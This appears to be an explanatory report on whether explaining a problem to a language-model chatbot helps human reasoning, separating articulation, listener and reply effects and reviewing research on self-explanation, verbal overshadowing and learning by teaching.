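# Language models as a rubber duck: whether explaining a problem to a chatbot improves human reasoning

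## The claim and what it could mean

In rubber duck debugging, a programmer who cannot see why some code fails explains it aloud, line by line, to a rubber duck or another object, and often notices the mistake partway through. Many people now explain problems unrelated to code to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and say that doing so helps them think. Unlike the duck, the model answers, so what programmers learned from ducks may not apply to language models.

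### Ducks, bears and chatbots

The name comes from *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a 1999 book by the programmers Andrew Hunt and David Thomas. As an undergraduate at Imperial College London, Thomas worked with a research assistant, Greg Pugh, who for several months carried a rubber duck around and placed it on his terminal while coding. In *Debugging*, a topic in the book's 2019 edition, Hunt and Thomas recommend explaining the problem to a colleague, who should nod along but need not speak. If no colleague is around, they suggest a duck, a teddy bear or a potted plant. They write that this works because you must "explicitly state things that you may take for granted" when you go through the code alone.

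The habit is probably older than the name. In *The Practice of Programming*, Kernighan and Pike (1999) gave the same advice in the same year and described a university computer centre that kept a teddy bear near its help desk. Students had to explain their bugs to the bear before they could speak to a human. A developer interviewed for *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) remembered a professor who had a similar rule and kept a bear on the filing cabinet. Six of the developers in that study praised the technique. Three would rather talk to a real person, but also found that putting the problem into words often brought the insight. In the University of Sydney's *Stuck on a problem?* (2025), the computing lecturer Elliot Varoy argues that the duck has an advantage over a person, because a human listener makes assumptions about what you have already tried and so may miss the mistake.

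All this testimony comes from people who like the method. Hunt and Thomas say it "often" works, and Kernighan and Pike say it works "remarkably well", but neither pair reports how many times it did not.

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, used to hand out rubber ducks. When the course went online in 2020, its staff added a virtual duck that students could type to. CS50 (2020) said the duck's vocabulary was limited, "but what matters is students' side of the conversation!" Three years later, the staff connected the duck to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. "Now we are bringing the duck to life," David Malan, who teaches the course, told Harvard Magazine in *Embracing AI* (2023). The new duck is a tutor that, according to CS50, leads students toward answers, whereas ChatGPT is "all too willing" to give them outright.

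A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce fluent text, and a chatbot uses one to continue a conversation. In *Teaching CS50 with AI*, Liu, Zenke and colleagues describe the new duck and point out that fluent text may be incorrect. Unlike a plastic duck, a model returns sentences about the problem, true or false, and can often do the whole task for the person.

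### What people say they gain

In *Why I explain my problems to a robot*, Klint calls the habit "robot ducking" and has practised it almost daily for two years. The essay's example is a purchase of white socks that, on a bad day, had grown into a crisis about brands, free shipping and personal identity. Klint typed all of this out to Claude. Typing forced the worries into an order, and most of them then turned out not to matter. Klint puts four or five threads into a message and barely reads the reply, writing that "the content of the reply matters less than the fact that it exists."

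In *Why talking to LLMs has improved my thinking*, O'Toole reports something close to the opposite. Programmers like O'Toole know many things they can't easily put into words, such as that a design is wrong before they can explain why. When the model puts such an idea into words, O'Toole recognises it and can then test, rearrange or discard it. Over time, O'Toole has begun to look for the precise words without a model.

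Klint attributes the benefit to what the person writes, while O'Toole attributes it to what the model writes. People say "it helps me think" about both. Neither writer can know whether an hour with a notebook would have helped as much, so this report uses their essays to state the claim, not as evidence for it.

The claim is common, at least among people who use these tools a lot. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 users of its model, Claude. When asked whether AI had brought them closer to what they hoped for, 17.2% described it as a thinking partner or creative collaborator. When asked about their worries, 16.3% mentioned losing their own mental skills. Everyone in the sample had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so the share describing AI as a thinking partner or collaborator would likely be lower among the general population.

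### A loop that skips the last item

Suppose a programmer wants to add up five prices: 4, 7, 2, 5 and 10. The total should be 28, and the program prints 18. The fault is in one line of Python:

`for i in range(len(prices) - 1):`

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so the five prices sit at positions 0 to 4. The programmer remembered this, subtracted one from the length of the list, and told the loop to run to 4. But `range(4)` stops before it reaches 4. The loop visits positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never touches the last price. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. (Kernighan and Pike tell of one in a text editor that deleted letters from a draft of their own book.)

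The programmer first explains the code to a rubber duck, saying "It starts at position 0 and goes up to position 4," then stops when they have to say what `range` does with a 4. If the programmer does better this way than by staring at the screen, the improvement is the **articulation effect**, which is the change in a person's reasoning that comes from putting the problem into words, with no one listening or replying.

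If a program that answers every message with "go on" replaces the duck, it contributes nothing about loops, but the programmer may write more carefully for something that seems to be reading, or may carry on past the point where talking to a duck begins to feel silly. Any further change of this sort is the **listener effect**, which comes from addressing someone or something that attends but adds no content. CS50's duck of 2020 came close to being such a program. The boundary is a little blurred, since an imaginative person may get part of the listener effect from the plastic duck.

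A language model's reply can contain more than "go on". One reply might be a question about which positions the loop visits. The programmer lists them, gets to 3, and sees the problem. Another might be an instruction to delete the "minus one", after which the program prints 28, perhaps before the programmer has explained anything. Both are cases of the **reply effect**, the further change that comes from what the listener says back. This effect can be negative, as when a reply wrongly identifies the list of prices as the cause and draws the programmer away from the right line of code.

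Each effect is a difference between two situations, and the effects add up to the full difference between using a model and thinking in silence. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each score is the number of bugs, out of ten, that a programmer comes to understand.

| Situation | Bugs understood | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stares at the code in silence | 4 | |
| Explains it to a duck | 6 | +2 (articulation effect) |
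| Explains it to a program that says "go on" | 7 | +1 (listener effect) |
| Explains it to a model that replies | 5 | −2 (reply effect) |

In this made-up case, the programmer does better by one bug with the model than in silence and would have good reason to feel grateful, but would have done better still with the duck. The subtraction isolates the effect of the reply only if the programmer explains equally well in the last three rows. Someone who expects an answer may explain less, and the resulting loss would then appear in the table as a harmful effect of the reply, even if every reply was harmless.

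Measuring the effect requires comparing different people, because nobody can meet the same bug for the first time twice. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the aid, so only luck separates the groups at the start. The control group goes without the aid, and its results show what would have happened anyway. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment of this kind by Bastani and colleagues, who assigned roughly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or with no access. Access raised performance during practice by 48%, but in a later exam without the model, the students who had had access scored 17% below the control group.

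The control group determines which effect an experiment can detect. If the control group works in silence, the result is the sum of all three effects, and Klint's kind of benefit can't be separated from O'Toole's. To isolate the reply effect, an experiment needs a control group that writes out the same explanation but receives no substantive reply.

### Four things "improves" can mean

In that trial, the exam result was the opposite of the practice result, so "improves" must be defined as carefully as the comparison. For the programmer with the loop, it could mean any of four things.

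The program may now print 28, which is a better answer. How well a person does while the model is available is their assisted performance. Or the programmer may have reasoned better, working out during the conversation that `range(4)` ends at 3. Asking them to explain the bug would show whether they had. The programmer may also write the loop correctly next week, with a list of customers and no model, which is unaided performance. Finally, the programmer may feel helped. That feeling has some value in itself, but it can occur with or without any of the other three.

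Psychologists have long distinguished the first of these from the third. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and cannot use the material later. They argue that research on chatbots often conflates the two. A meta-analysis of 69 studies, intended to measure the effect of tools like ChatGPT on "student learning", pooled measures of academic performance instead. It reported a large gain of 0.7 standard deviations, which Yan and colleagues think probably reflects immediate success at the task.

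*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measured three of the four outcomes in one study, using endgame puzzles from the board game Othello. In the first puzzle, 111 people played with a chatbot and 100 played alone. The chatbot had the best move available at every turn, so its users predictably finished with more discs, averaging 27.3 of 64 against 21.5. Everyone then played two related puzzles without help. The chatbot group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be due to chance. Yet its members rated their success on those two puzzles higher than the other group did (2.95 against 2.51).

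People can also overestimate their performance while they still have AI assistance. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning by Fernandes and colleagues, with 698 participants, in which AI assistance made answers more accurate but participants substantially overestimated how well they had done.

This limits what a satisfaction survey can establish. Liu and colleagues surveyed CS50's roughly 500 on-campus students, and 47% called the course's AI tools "very helpful" and another 26% "helpful". Those are good results for the fourth outcome, but students would have answered much the same way whether they had learned to find their own bugs or had only got through the week's homework.

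### The argument in four premises

People who compare a chatbot to a rubber duck are making an argument, though they seldom spell it out. It has four premises:

1. Articulation improves reasoning.
2. People who converse with a model do articulate.
3. The model's replies do not undo the gain.
4. The gain is real and not only felt.

The programmers' tradition and research on self-explanation, which means explaining to oneself why each step of a solution or text holds, both support the first premise. But debugging may be an unusually favorable case. The program prints 18, so the programmer knows that something is wrong, and can check each sentence of the explanation against a line of code. Someone explaining a business plan or a family quarrel has no such check, and might end up stating the same mistake more fluently.

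The second premise is that people habitually explain their problems when they use a chatbot. Using a rubber duck requires explaining the problem, but a chatbot user can paste an error message and write "fix this" without explaining anything.

The third premise can hold even if the replies are useless, as long as they do no more harm than explaining the problem does good. Replies could break it by coming too early, so that the person drops an explanation that was about to succeed. They could also be wrong but persuasive, which matters if people follow them (over-reliance), or they could approve a faulty explanation that the person could still have doubted when talking to a silent duck.

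The fourth premise has to be separate because people use their own sense of progress to judge whether a chatbot has helped them, and among the Othello players that sense was higher in a group that had made no reliable progress.

If all four premises hold, talking to a model is better than thinking in silence, but not necessarily better than talking to a duck. To be better than the duck, the model would need listener and reply effects that add up to more than zero, which is a stronger claim than the third premise makes. The argument also does not cover O'Toole's case, in which the model does much of the articulating. A model could help in that way even if the first two premises were false, but the evidence would then have to come from studies of replies, not from what programmers have learned from ducks.

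## Why putting a problem into words can help, and when it does not

The German writer Heinrich von Kleist noticed before programmers did that talking about a problem can solve it. He described the effect in an essay that Sea Urchin's *Gedanken beim Reden* dates to 1805. When he was stuck on a legal dispute or an algebra problem, he would mention it to his sister, who sat working behind him and knew neither the law books nor the mathematicians' work. He would soon find an answer that hours of brooding might not have given him.

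In *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking*, Pastelegram's English version of the essay, Kleist says he starts with only an "obscure inkling" of the answer. Once he has begun a sentence, he must find an end for it, and the search turns the inkling into a clear thought. He gives himself time to think by drawing out his conjunctions and adding unnecessary phrases. But when he has finished thinking before he speaks, putting the thought into words doesn't develop it further.

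Kleist also found that a gesture from his sister, as if she wanted to interrupt, spurred him on. That would be a listener effect, and because she was in the room, we can't separate it from the articulation effect in his story. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether articulation improves reasoning, which is the first premise of the rubber duck argument, and have several ideas about why it might help.

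### Filling in missing steps

The most researched idea is that people who explain something have to supply steps that nobody gave them. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1989 study by Chi and other colleagues. Eight college students read part of a physics textbook and then studied three worked examples, whose solutions listed what to do but seldom why. The researchers asked the students to explain whatever they understood as they read, and later gave them problems to solve. The four who did better on the problems (82% correct) had produced an average of 15.3 self-explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the four who did worse (46% correct).

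Eight students are too few to support a firm conclusion, and stronger students may simply explain more. So in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted students to explain. They gave 24 eighth graders a 101-sentence passage about the heart and blood circulation. Fourteen students explained each sentence after reading it, and ten read the whole passage twice. All were tested before and after the reading. The explainers gained 32 percentage points and the rereaders 22. On the hardest questions, which the passage did not answer directly, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

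For example, one student read two sentences about the heart and learned that the septum divides it lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. While explaining them, the student concluded that the septum is "like a wall" that keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing, though neither sentence stated this. That conclusion supplies most of the answer to a later question about why a hole in the septum would make the delivery of oxygen less efficient.

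Such inferences draw on what people have read or already know. Chi and colleagues found that 41% of the students' explanations combined the current sentence with an earlier one, and 30% combined it with common sense or background knowledge. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a report on the physics students, likewise traces their explanations to deduction from the textbook and generalisation from the examples. Talking to a duck can help a programmer recall that `range(4)` stops before 4, but if they never learned this, they can only discover that something is missing.

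The 1994 study also did not isolate the effect of putting ideas into words. An experimenter sat with the explainers, asked "What do you mean?" when they were vague, and at 22 points asked what a part of the circulatory system was for, so some of the benefit may have come from the questions. The explainers also spent far longer on the passage, averaging two hours and five minutes against the comparison group's one hour and six minutes, although the researchers had tried to make the times roughly equal.

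### Exposing assumptions

Chi and colleagues describe a case that fits Hunt and Thomas's view that explaining brings out what people take for granted. Before reading the passage, one student believed that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. While explaining a sentence that said blood from the lungs returns to the heart, the student remarked that the blood "has to go back to the heart" first, and so corrected the earlier belief.

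Chi and colleagues contrast this with a student in another researcher's study who had read about blood clots. Asked how a cut heals, the student described platelets forming a scab. Asked for their own theory, the student said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Both explanations were complete and coherent, and the student had learned the new one without giving up the old one. Chi and colleagues think that explaining in small pieces gives people more chances to notice such a conflict than explaining everything at once. If so, programmers are right to explain their code to the duck line by line. But the argument rests on a few cases, since the experiment did not compare the two ways of explaining.

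Some assumptions can also go unnoticed however much a person explains the problem. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) uses an old riddle as an illustration. A man dies in a car accident and his son is rushed to hospital, where the doctor looks at the boy and gasps, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. Someone who pictures a male doctor can restate every sentence of the riddle accurately without mentioning the doctor's sex, because none of the sentences depends on it.

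### Slowing down

People speak and write more slowly than they think, which might give them time to reject the first answer that comes to mind. The evidence for this is thin. *To Write or Not to Write* cites experiments by Geipel and Keysar (2021) in which people who heard problems were more likely to give the tempting wrong answer than people who read them. That suggests that written language encourages more careful thought, but the experiments didn't test whether people reason better when they put their own reasoning into words.

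In one experiment, students who thought aloud did worse than those who worked in silence on a well-known puzzle where slowing down seems likely to help. The lilies on a lake double in number every day and will cover the lake in 60 days, and the solver has to work out when they will cover half of it. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, gave this puzzle to 80 students, half of whom worked in silence while the other half said their thoughts aloud. The puzzle was solved by 70% of the silent group and 48% of those who talked. This was one of 32 problems tested, so a difference of that size could well be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that talking protects people from their first answer.

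### Finding out how little one understands

An explanation that fails partway can still be useful, because it shows the speaker what they don't understand. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote out every step of the mechanism and how each step caused the next. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

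In several versions of the experiment, people rated their knowledge lower after writing the explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as how to cook pasta). Other researchers have since found the same illusion in children and experts.

One reason for the illusion, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how radio waves work. A programmer who has typed `range(len(prices))` a hundred times may likewise assume they understand it because they can use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily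 get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

Whether putting a problem into words helps depends partly on what a person is asked to write. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes the abstract of a study by Fernbach and colleagues. It reports that explaining in detail how a public policy would work undermined people's illusion that they understood it, while listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not. Someone who tells a chatbot why their business plan is good is also listing reasons, and may finish as confident as they began. Describing how a stranger would hear of the product and what would make them pay for it is more likely to reveal a gap in the plan.

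Lower confidence improves calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, only if they had been too confident. It also doesn't fix the plan. And people can fail to explain things they know. Kleist complained about examiners who ask a student "What is the state?" without any warm-up and take silence for ignorance, when the same student would easily have found a definition in the middle of a lively discussion. O'Toole, the programmer who can sense that a design is wrong before being able to say why, would presumably also do badly in such an exam.

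### How much explaining helps on average

Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 64 studies of self-explanation, with 5,917 participants. Each study compared people who were told or prompted to explain with people who were not. Those asked to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person asked to explain did better than about 71% of the comparison group.

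The researchers excluded studies in which people explained to someone else or an experimenter kept reminding them to talk. Their average is therefore closer to the effect of articulation alone than Chi's result is. However, a prompt still directs people to what needs explaining, which a rubber duck cannot do.

The advantage was 0.67 when the comparison group received only the lesson, and 0.35 when it received a ready-made explanation. So part of the benefit comes from having an explanation, whoever wrote it, and a chatbot could provide that part. But people who produced their own explanations did better than people who read somebody else's, even though the ready-made ones were presumably more often correct.

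Asking people to explain a concept worked better than asking them to explain their own planning or performance, which had no detectable benefit. In two studies people only picked an explanation from a list, and the average benefit (0.24) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Studies from East Asia found larger effects than those from North America or Europe, but there were only six, and most had people study a text and gave the comparison group nothing extra, which may explain the difference. Bisra and colleagues detected no difference in benefit between school subjects, levels of schooling, or prompts given before, during and after the lesson.

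A larger worry is that explaining takes longer than reading, and most of the studies did not report how long each group spent. The explainers' advantage was 0.72 in studies where they took longer, compared with 0.41 where the two groups took about the same time. The difference could be due to chance, but 0.41 is the fairer estimate for someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of time. Even that may be too high in some settings. McEldoon and colleagues (2013) gave one group of schoolchildren extra mathematics problems to fill the time that another group spent explaining, and the two groups learned about equally well.

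Nearly all these studies measured what people had learned from a lesson, so they are evidence about how well people later perform without help. The programmer with the broken loop needs to find a bug now, and a person can get better at loops in general without finding that bug.

### Thinking aloud is not explaining

Psychologists often ask people to think aloud to study how they solve problems. Ericsson and Simon, who developed the method, worked out what kind of talking would leave the thinking unchanged. People who think aloud say whatever is already passing through their mind, whereas people who explain have to give reasons, and must often come up with thoughts that would not otherwise have occurred to them. Gilhooly and colleagues therefore told their talking group not to explain anything, and to act "as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself".

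Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made no difference to how well people did (the correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than silent workers. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down, so extra time alone can't account for the improvement.

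The null result for thinking aloud has exceptions. *Sample records for thinking aloud affect* lists an experiment by Fox and Charness (2010) in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. In their title, they describe this as a gain of eleven IQ points in ten minutes. But when Gilhooly and colleagues tested students with an average age of 22, the students did worse on Raven's items when they thought aloud (41% correct against 54%). Age might explain the difference, or either result might be a fluke.

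The distinction applies to what people type to a chatbot. If the programmer writes, "It says 18, I've tried changing the list, it's probably the loop again, I hate this," they are thinking aloud, and the pooled studies give no reason to expect typing it to help. If they write instead, "The loop has to reach position 4, and it does, because `range` is given a 4," they have made a claim and given a reason for it. The reason is false, which they can check. Klint's long messages about socks seem to fall between the two, since putting worries in order takes more than saying them.

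Anyone can turn the first kind of message into the second. Seneca's *Self-Explaining* lists prompts that Chi and colleagues used, which asked students what new information each line gave them, how it related to what they had already read, and whether it raised any questions. These prompts work nearly as well for a line of code as for a sentence about the heart, and the person using them doesn't need a reply.

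### When words get in the way

Putting things into words makes people worse at some tasks. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the Surface*, point out that describing a face can make people less able to recognise it afterwards, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. They suggest that the words draw attention to features that are easy to name and away from the relations between features, which are harder to name.

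Putting reasons into words can impair judgments of taste in the same way. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked people to rate strawberry jams. The ratings of people who simply tasted the jams agreed quite well with those of *Consumer Reports* experts. People who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the experts, and their ratings closely followed their written reasons. Explaining helped Chi's students, but these people seem to have found reasons that were easy to state and then come to believe them.

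In their 1993 experiments, Schooler and colleagues tested whether the same harm extends to problem solving. They used insight problems, in which people tend to get stuck on an obvious approach until a different one suddenly occurs to them. In the first experiment, students had six minutes for each problem. After two minutes, the experimenters interrupted them for a minute and a half. During the break, some did a crossword, while others wrote down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the problem, including any solutions they had tried. The crossword group solved 45.8% of the problems and the writing group 35.6%.

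A second experiment added a group that worked without interruption, to check whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. This group solved 51.2% of the problems, against 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers, so the writing seems to have hurt performance. On one problem, a few writers wrote down the correct solution without recognising it. In both experiments, though, the writers were already slightly behind before they had written anything. That may be chance, or people may think differently when they know they will have to report their thinking.

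The third and fourth experiments replaced the writing with thinking aloud and added ordinary problems that people can solve step by step. In the fourth, half of the conditions also included a hint that explained what insight problems are and advised students to try a different approach if they felt stuck. Without the hint, students who thought aloud solved 35 percentage points fewer insight problems than silent students, but the two groups differed by less than 2 points on the step-by-step problems. With the hint, students who thought aloud did worse on both kinds, by 22 points on the insight problems and 29 on the others. Schooler and colleagues suspect that the hint led people to treat every problem as if it might need insight. They concluded that insight depends on mental processes that people cannot report and that talking disrupts.

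Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Gilhooly and colleagues noticed that at least two of the three insight problems in those later experiments were largely spatial (one asks people to turn a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them), whereas the step-by-step problems were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore have interfered with picturing the coins rather than with insight. To separate the two explanations, they used eight problems of each of four kinds. The table shows the share their students solved, excluding a few problems that nearly everyone or hardly anyone could do.

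| Kind of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, needs insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial, needs insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, step by step | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, step by step | 41% | 35% |

Gilhooly and colleagues found that thinking aloud was somewhat worse for spatial problems than for verbal ones, but its effect did not detectably depend on whether a problem needed insight. The spatial difference was small, and Fox, Ericsson and Best did not find that thinking aloud was harmful in visual tasks generally. Gilhooly's study is a better test of whether thinking aloud blocks insight than Schooler's third experiment, because it used twice as many people per group and many more problems. Gilhooly and colleagues also cite Fleck and Weisberg, who found no harm on a classic insight problem about a candle.

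In *When distraction helps*, Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) list successful and failed replications, and note that failures have become more common over time. In their own experiment, they gave three spatial insight problems to 96 people, who worked in silence, thought aloud, recited numbers, or listened to recorded numbers. Those who thought aloud lagged behind until past the middle of the time allowed, but caught up by the end. Those who recited or listened to numbers did better than those who worked in silence, as one would expect if talking to oneself under one's breath also hinders insight.

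Thinking aloud, then, probably does little lasting damage to insight. But Gilhooly, Ball and their colleagues did not retest Schooler and colleagues' first two experiments, in which people stopped work and wrote down what they had tried so far. That is very close to how a stuck person starts a conversation with a chatbot. Schooler and colleagues found that this writing harmed insight in both experiments, which had 209 students altogether. Both used the same small set of problems, though, so the spatial ones may explain the harm here too.

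### Which problems suit the method

The first premise is most likely to hold when the answer is somewhere in the steps the person is explaining and they already know enough to recognise it. Examples include the faulty loop, a physics solution with the reasons left out, a passage about the heart, and a policy whose effects someone thinks they could trace. Most of the rubber duck's reputation comes from problems like these.

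Such problems usually come with something that can prove an explanation wrong. About a quarter of the self-explanations that Chi and colleagues collected were false, but these did not seem to hold the students back. The researchers suspect this was because the next few sentences of the textbook, which were always correct, would contradict a mistake. These experiments can't show whether false explanations are still harmless when no such correction follows, as in a family quarrel. The jam tasters also had nothing to correct them, and they ended up believing their own reasons.

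For spatial problems, drawing may help more than explaining. In Chi's experiment, all the students who drew a lot of diagrams were also among those who explained the most. The researchers wondered whether drawing might work in the same way as explaining, but they did not test it separately.

Whether explaining helps is harder to judge when someone is stuck, because that is when people most want to talk to a duck and also when the obvious approach may be wrong. If the bug is in the code the programmer is explaining, going through it line by line will probably help. But if the code is already correct and the computer is running an old copy of the file, the programmer can explain every line perfectly, find nothing wrong, and go through the same code again.

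## Whether having a listener adds anything

Explaining code to a colleague who nods might help a programmer more than explaining it to a rubber duck. To measure this listener effect, researchers have to keep the task and the talking the same and change only who or what the person is talking to.

### A robot that nods

Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023), in *Robot Duck Debugging*, came closest to doing this. They recruited 101 people to think aloud while working on a tablet. Technical faults spoiled the data from 11, which left 90. Thirty spoke to a giant rubber duck and 60 to a robot with a humanlike face. The researchers called both listeners Alex and told participants that Alex had no insight into the solutions.

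The robot responded only to the sound of the speaker's voice and did not understand the words. For 29 people, it followed a fixed rule, nodding or murmuring something like "hmm" shortly after the speaker's pitch dropped. For the other 31, a neural network trained on 80 minutes of recorded conversation between people chose when to respond, which made the robot nod much more often.

Everyone had seven minutes for a logic quiz and up to seven to rank 15 items by how much each would help them survive after an imagined spaceship crash on the Moon. Neither robot reliably changed how much people talked, how well they did on the quiz, how long they took over the ranking, or how demanding and engaging they found the tasks. On average, people answered 8.4 quiz questions with the duck, and 8.9 and 8.6 with the two robots. For correct answers, F(2,84) = 0.21 and p = 0.81, which means that if the listener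 made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 81% of the time.

A small listener effect could still exist, because an experiment with about 30 people per condition would usually miss it. People with the trained robot talked more during the Moon task (2.55 seconds of speech per second of silence, compared with 1.73 for the duck) and finished it 40 seconds sooner, but individuals varied so much that chance could explain both differences.

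The experiment also had no silent condition, so it can't show whether talking to the duck was better than saying nothing. The duck may have produced some of the listener effect, because it had a name, participants introduced themselves to it before they started, and they wore microphones that recorded what they said. Participants were also thinking aloud rather than explaining, and thinking aloud doesn't improve performance on average. A listener might matter more to someone who is trying to make a point clear.

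Parreira and colleagues suggest that people became absorbed in the tasks and hardly noticed the robot, since they were looking at the tablet most of the time. They also think its humanlike face raised expectations that its behaviour didn't meet, so people concluded it wasn't following them. One participant called the robot responsive but missed the "emotional feedback" of a human, and others found it intimidating.

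Parreira and colleagues had expected the robot to help because earlier studies with children had found benefits. Wijnen and colleagues found that children gave longer and more relevant explanations when they had a robot to talk to. Ramachandran and colleagues found that children who thought aloud with a robot learned more than children without one, and that the benefit lasted. But Ramachandran's robot also gave tutoring notes and reminded the children to keep talking, so some of the benefit probably came from what the robot said. The children in Ramachandran's comparison group had no robot, whereas the adults in Parreira's 2023 comparison group had a rubber duck. Children may also find it easier to believe that a robot is listening.

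### Believing that someone is there

If people ignored the robot because they knew it understood nothing, a listener they thought could understand them might have more effect. *The Mere Belief of Social Interaction Improves Learning* (Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, 2007) tested this with 35 college students, who read a page about how the body produces a fever. Each student then played a board game with a woman called Alyssa, put on a virtual reality headset, and met a computer-drawn character across a table. Some students were told that Alyssa controlled the character and others that a computer did, though a computer controlled it for everyone. The students read nine questions aloud to the character, which gave them all the same recorded answers.

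Those who believed they were talking to Alyssa did better on a later test, averaging 1.2 out of 2 points per question, compared with 0.98 for the others. The advantage was the same on six questions that had not come up in the conversation. Okita and colleagues also measured the students' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. On questions that students later answered fully, arousal was highest while they were reading the question aloud, before the character replied. This suggests that addressing a person helped them learn, regardless of the reply. However, the sample was small, and the result only just reached statistical significance. The students were also reading from a script, so the experiment doesn't show that an audience improves people's own explanations.

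*Learning-by-Teaching with ChatGPT* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people explained in less detail, often with a few keywords, when they believed a program was reading, even though the responses they received were identical. Chatbot users also know they are talking to a program. However, the paper cites evidence that learners often see ChatGPT as humanlike, so people may explain more to it than they did to older programs.

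A more convincing listener can also make people perform worse. In *Social interaction in augmented reality* (Miller, Jun and colleagues, 2019), people did better on an easy task and worse on a hard one when a virtual character was present than when they worked alone. Psychologists have found the same pattern with human onlookers. Vanderbilt University describes two experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings from one peg to another. People solved a three-ring version, demonstrated the solution to a person or a computer, and then tried a four-ring version without an audience. The researchers expected a human audience to help, but those who had demonstrated to a person did significantly worse on the harder puzzle.

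Explaining to a live audience can also be harder than explaining to a camera. In *Improving Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Interaction as a Generative Learning Activity*, Wang, Cheng and Mayer (2023) gave college students a lesson on how nerve cells signal to each other, then had each student teach it to a camera, one student or a group. According to EdCentral's *The benefit of learning by teaching*, those who faced the camera gave fuller explanations and commented more on their own understanding. They later remembered more than those who taught one student or a group, and they had slower pulses. The researchers suspect that a live audience draws the speaker's attention away from the material.

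So a person stuck on a hard problem may be better off with a listener whose presence they barely notice. A chatbot's lack of a face could be an advantage, but these experiments didn't include a chatbot.

### Teaching a pupil

People may prepare an explanation differently when the listener needs it. *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect* (Chase, Chin and colleagues, 2009) studied 62 eighth graders who used Betty's Brain, a program in which students draw a map of causes and effects. The program then answers questions by following the links in the map, and its answers can be right or wrong. Half the classes believed that the map was the brain of a character they were teaching. The others used the same software but believed they were making the map for their own learning.

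Over two days, the students with a pupil edited their maps more often (12.7 times a day, compared with 8.1) and tested them more often (3.8 times, compared with 1.7). They also spent nearly twice as long reading the text about fever. On the first day only the cover story differed, so this extra effort came from the belief that someone depended on them. Chase and colleagues called this the protégé effect. The students with a pupil also did better on the harder questions in a later test. On the hardest questions, their lower achievers matched the higher achievers in the other group.

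The extra effort went mostly into reading and revising, which a programmer who talks to a duck for two minutes doesn't do. More effort doesn't guarantee learning, either. *Teaching without learning*, a Lund University poster on 94 Swedish fifth and sixth graders, reports that the protégé effect was stronger in children who thought their computer pupil was intelligent, but didn't correlate with what the children knew at the end.

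To separate the listener effect from the articulation effect, researchers need to compare people who explain to someone else with people who explain to themselves. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, review studies of students who taught an absent or imaginary pupil. In many of them, the comparison group only reread the material or prepared for a test, so any benefit could have come from articulation. But three of the experiments in the review included a group that explained to themselves, and in none of the three did having an audience help:

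| Experiment | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roscoe and Chi, 2008 | A pupil in the room | Self-explainers ahead by 1.13 standard deviations |
| Roscoe and Chi, 2008 | A video camera | Self-explainers ahead by 1.64 |
| Lachner and others, 2021, first experiment | Imaginary pupil, in writing | No reliable difference |
| Lachner and others, 2021, second experiment | Imaginary pupil, in writing | Self-explainers ahead by 0.59 on applying the material, no reliable difference in recall |

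Differences of more than one standard deviation are suspiciously large for this kind of research, but it makes sense that explaining to oneself would work better than explaining to a pupil. People explaining to themselves can stay on a sentence that confuses them, without the pressure to keep going and sound as if they know the subject.

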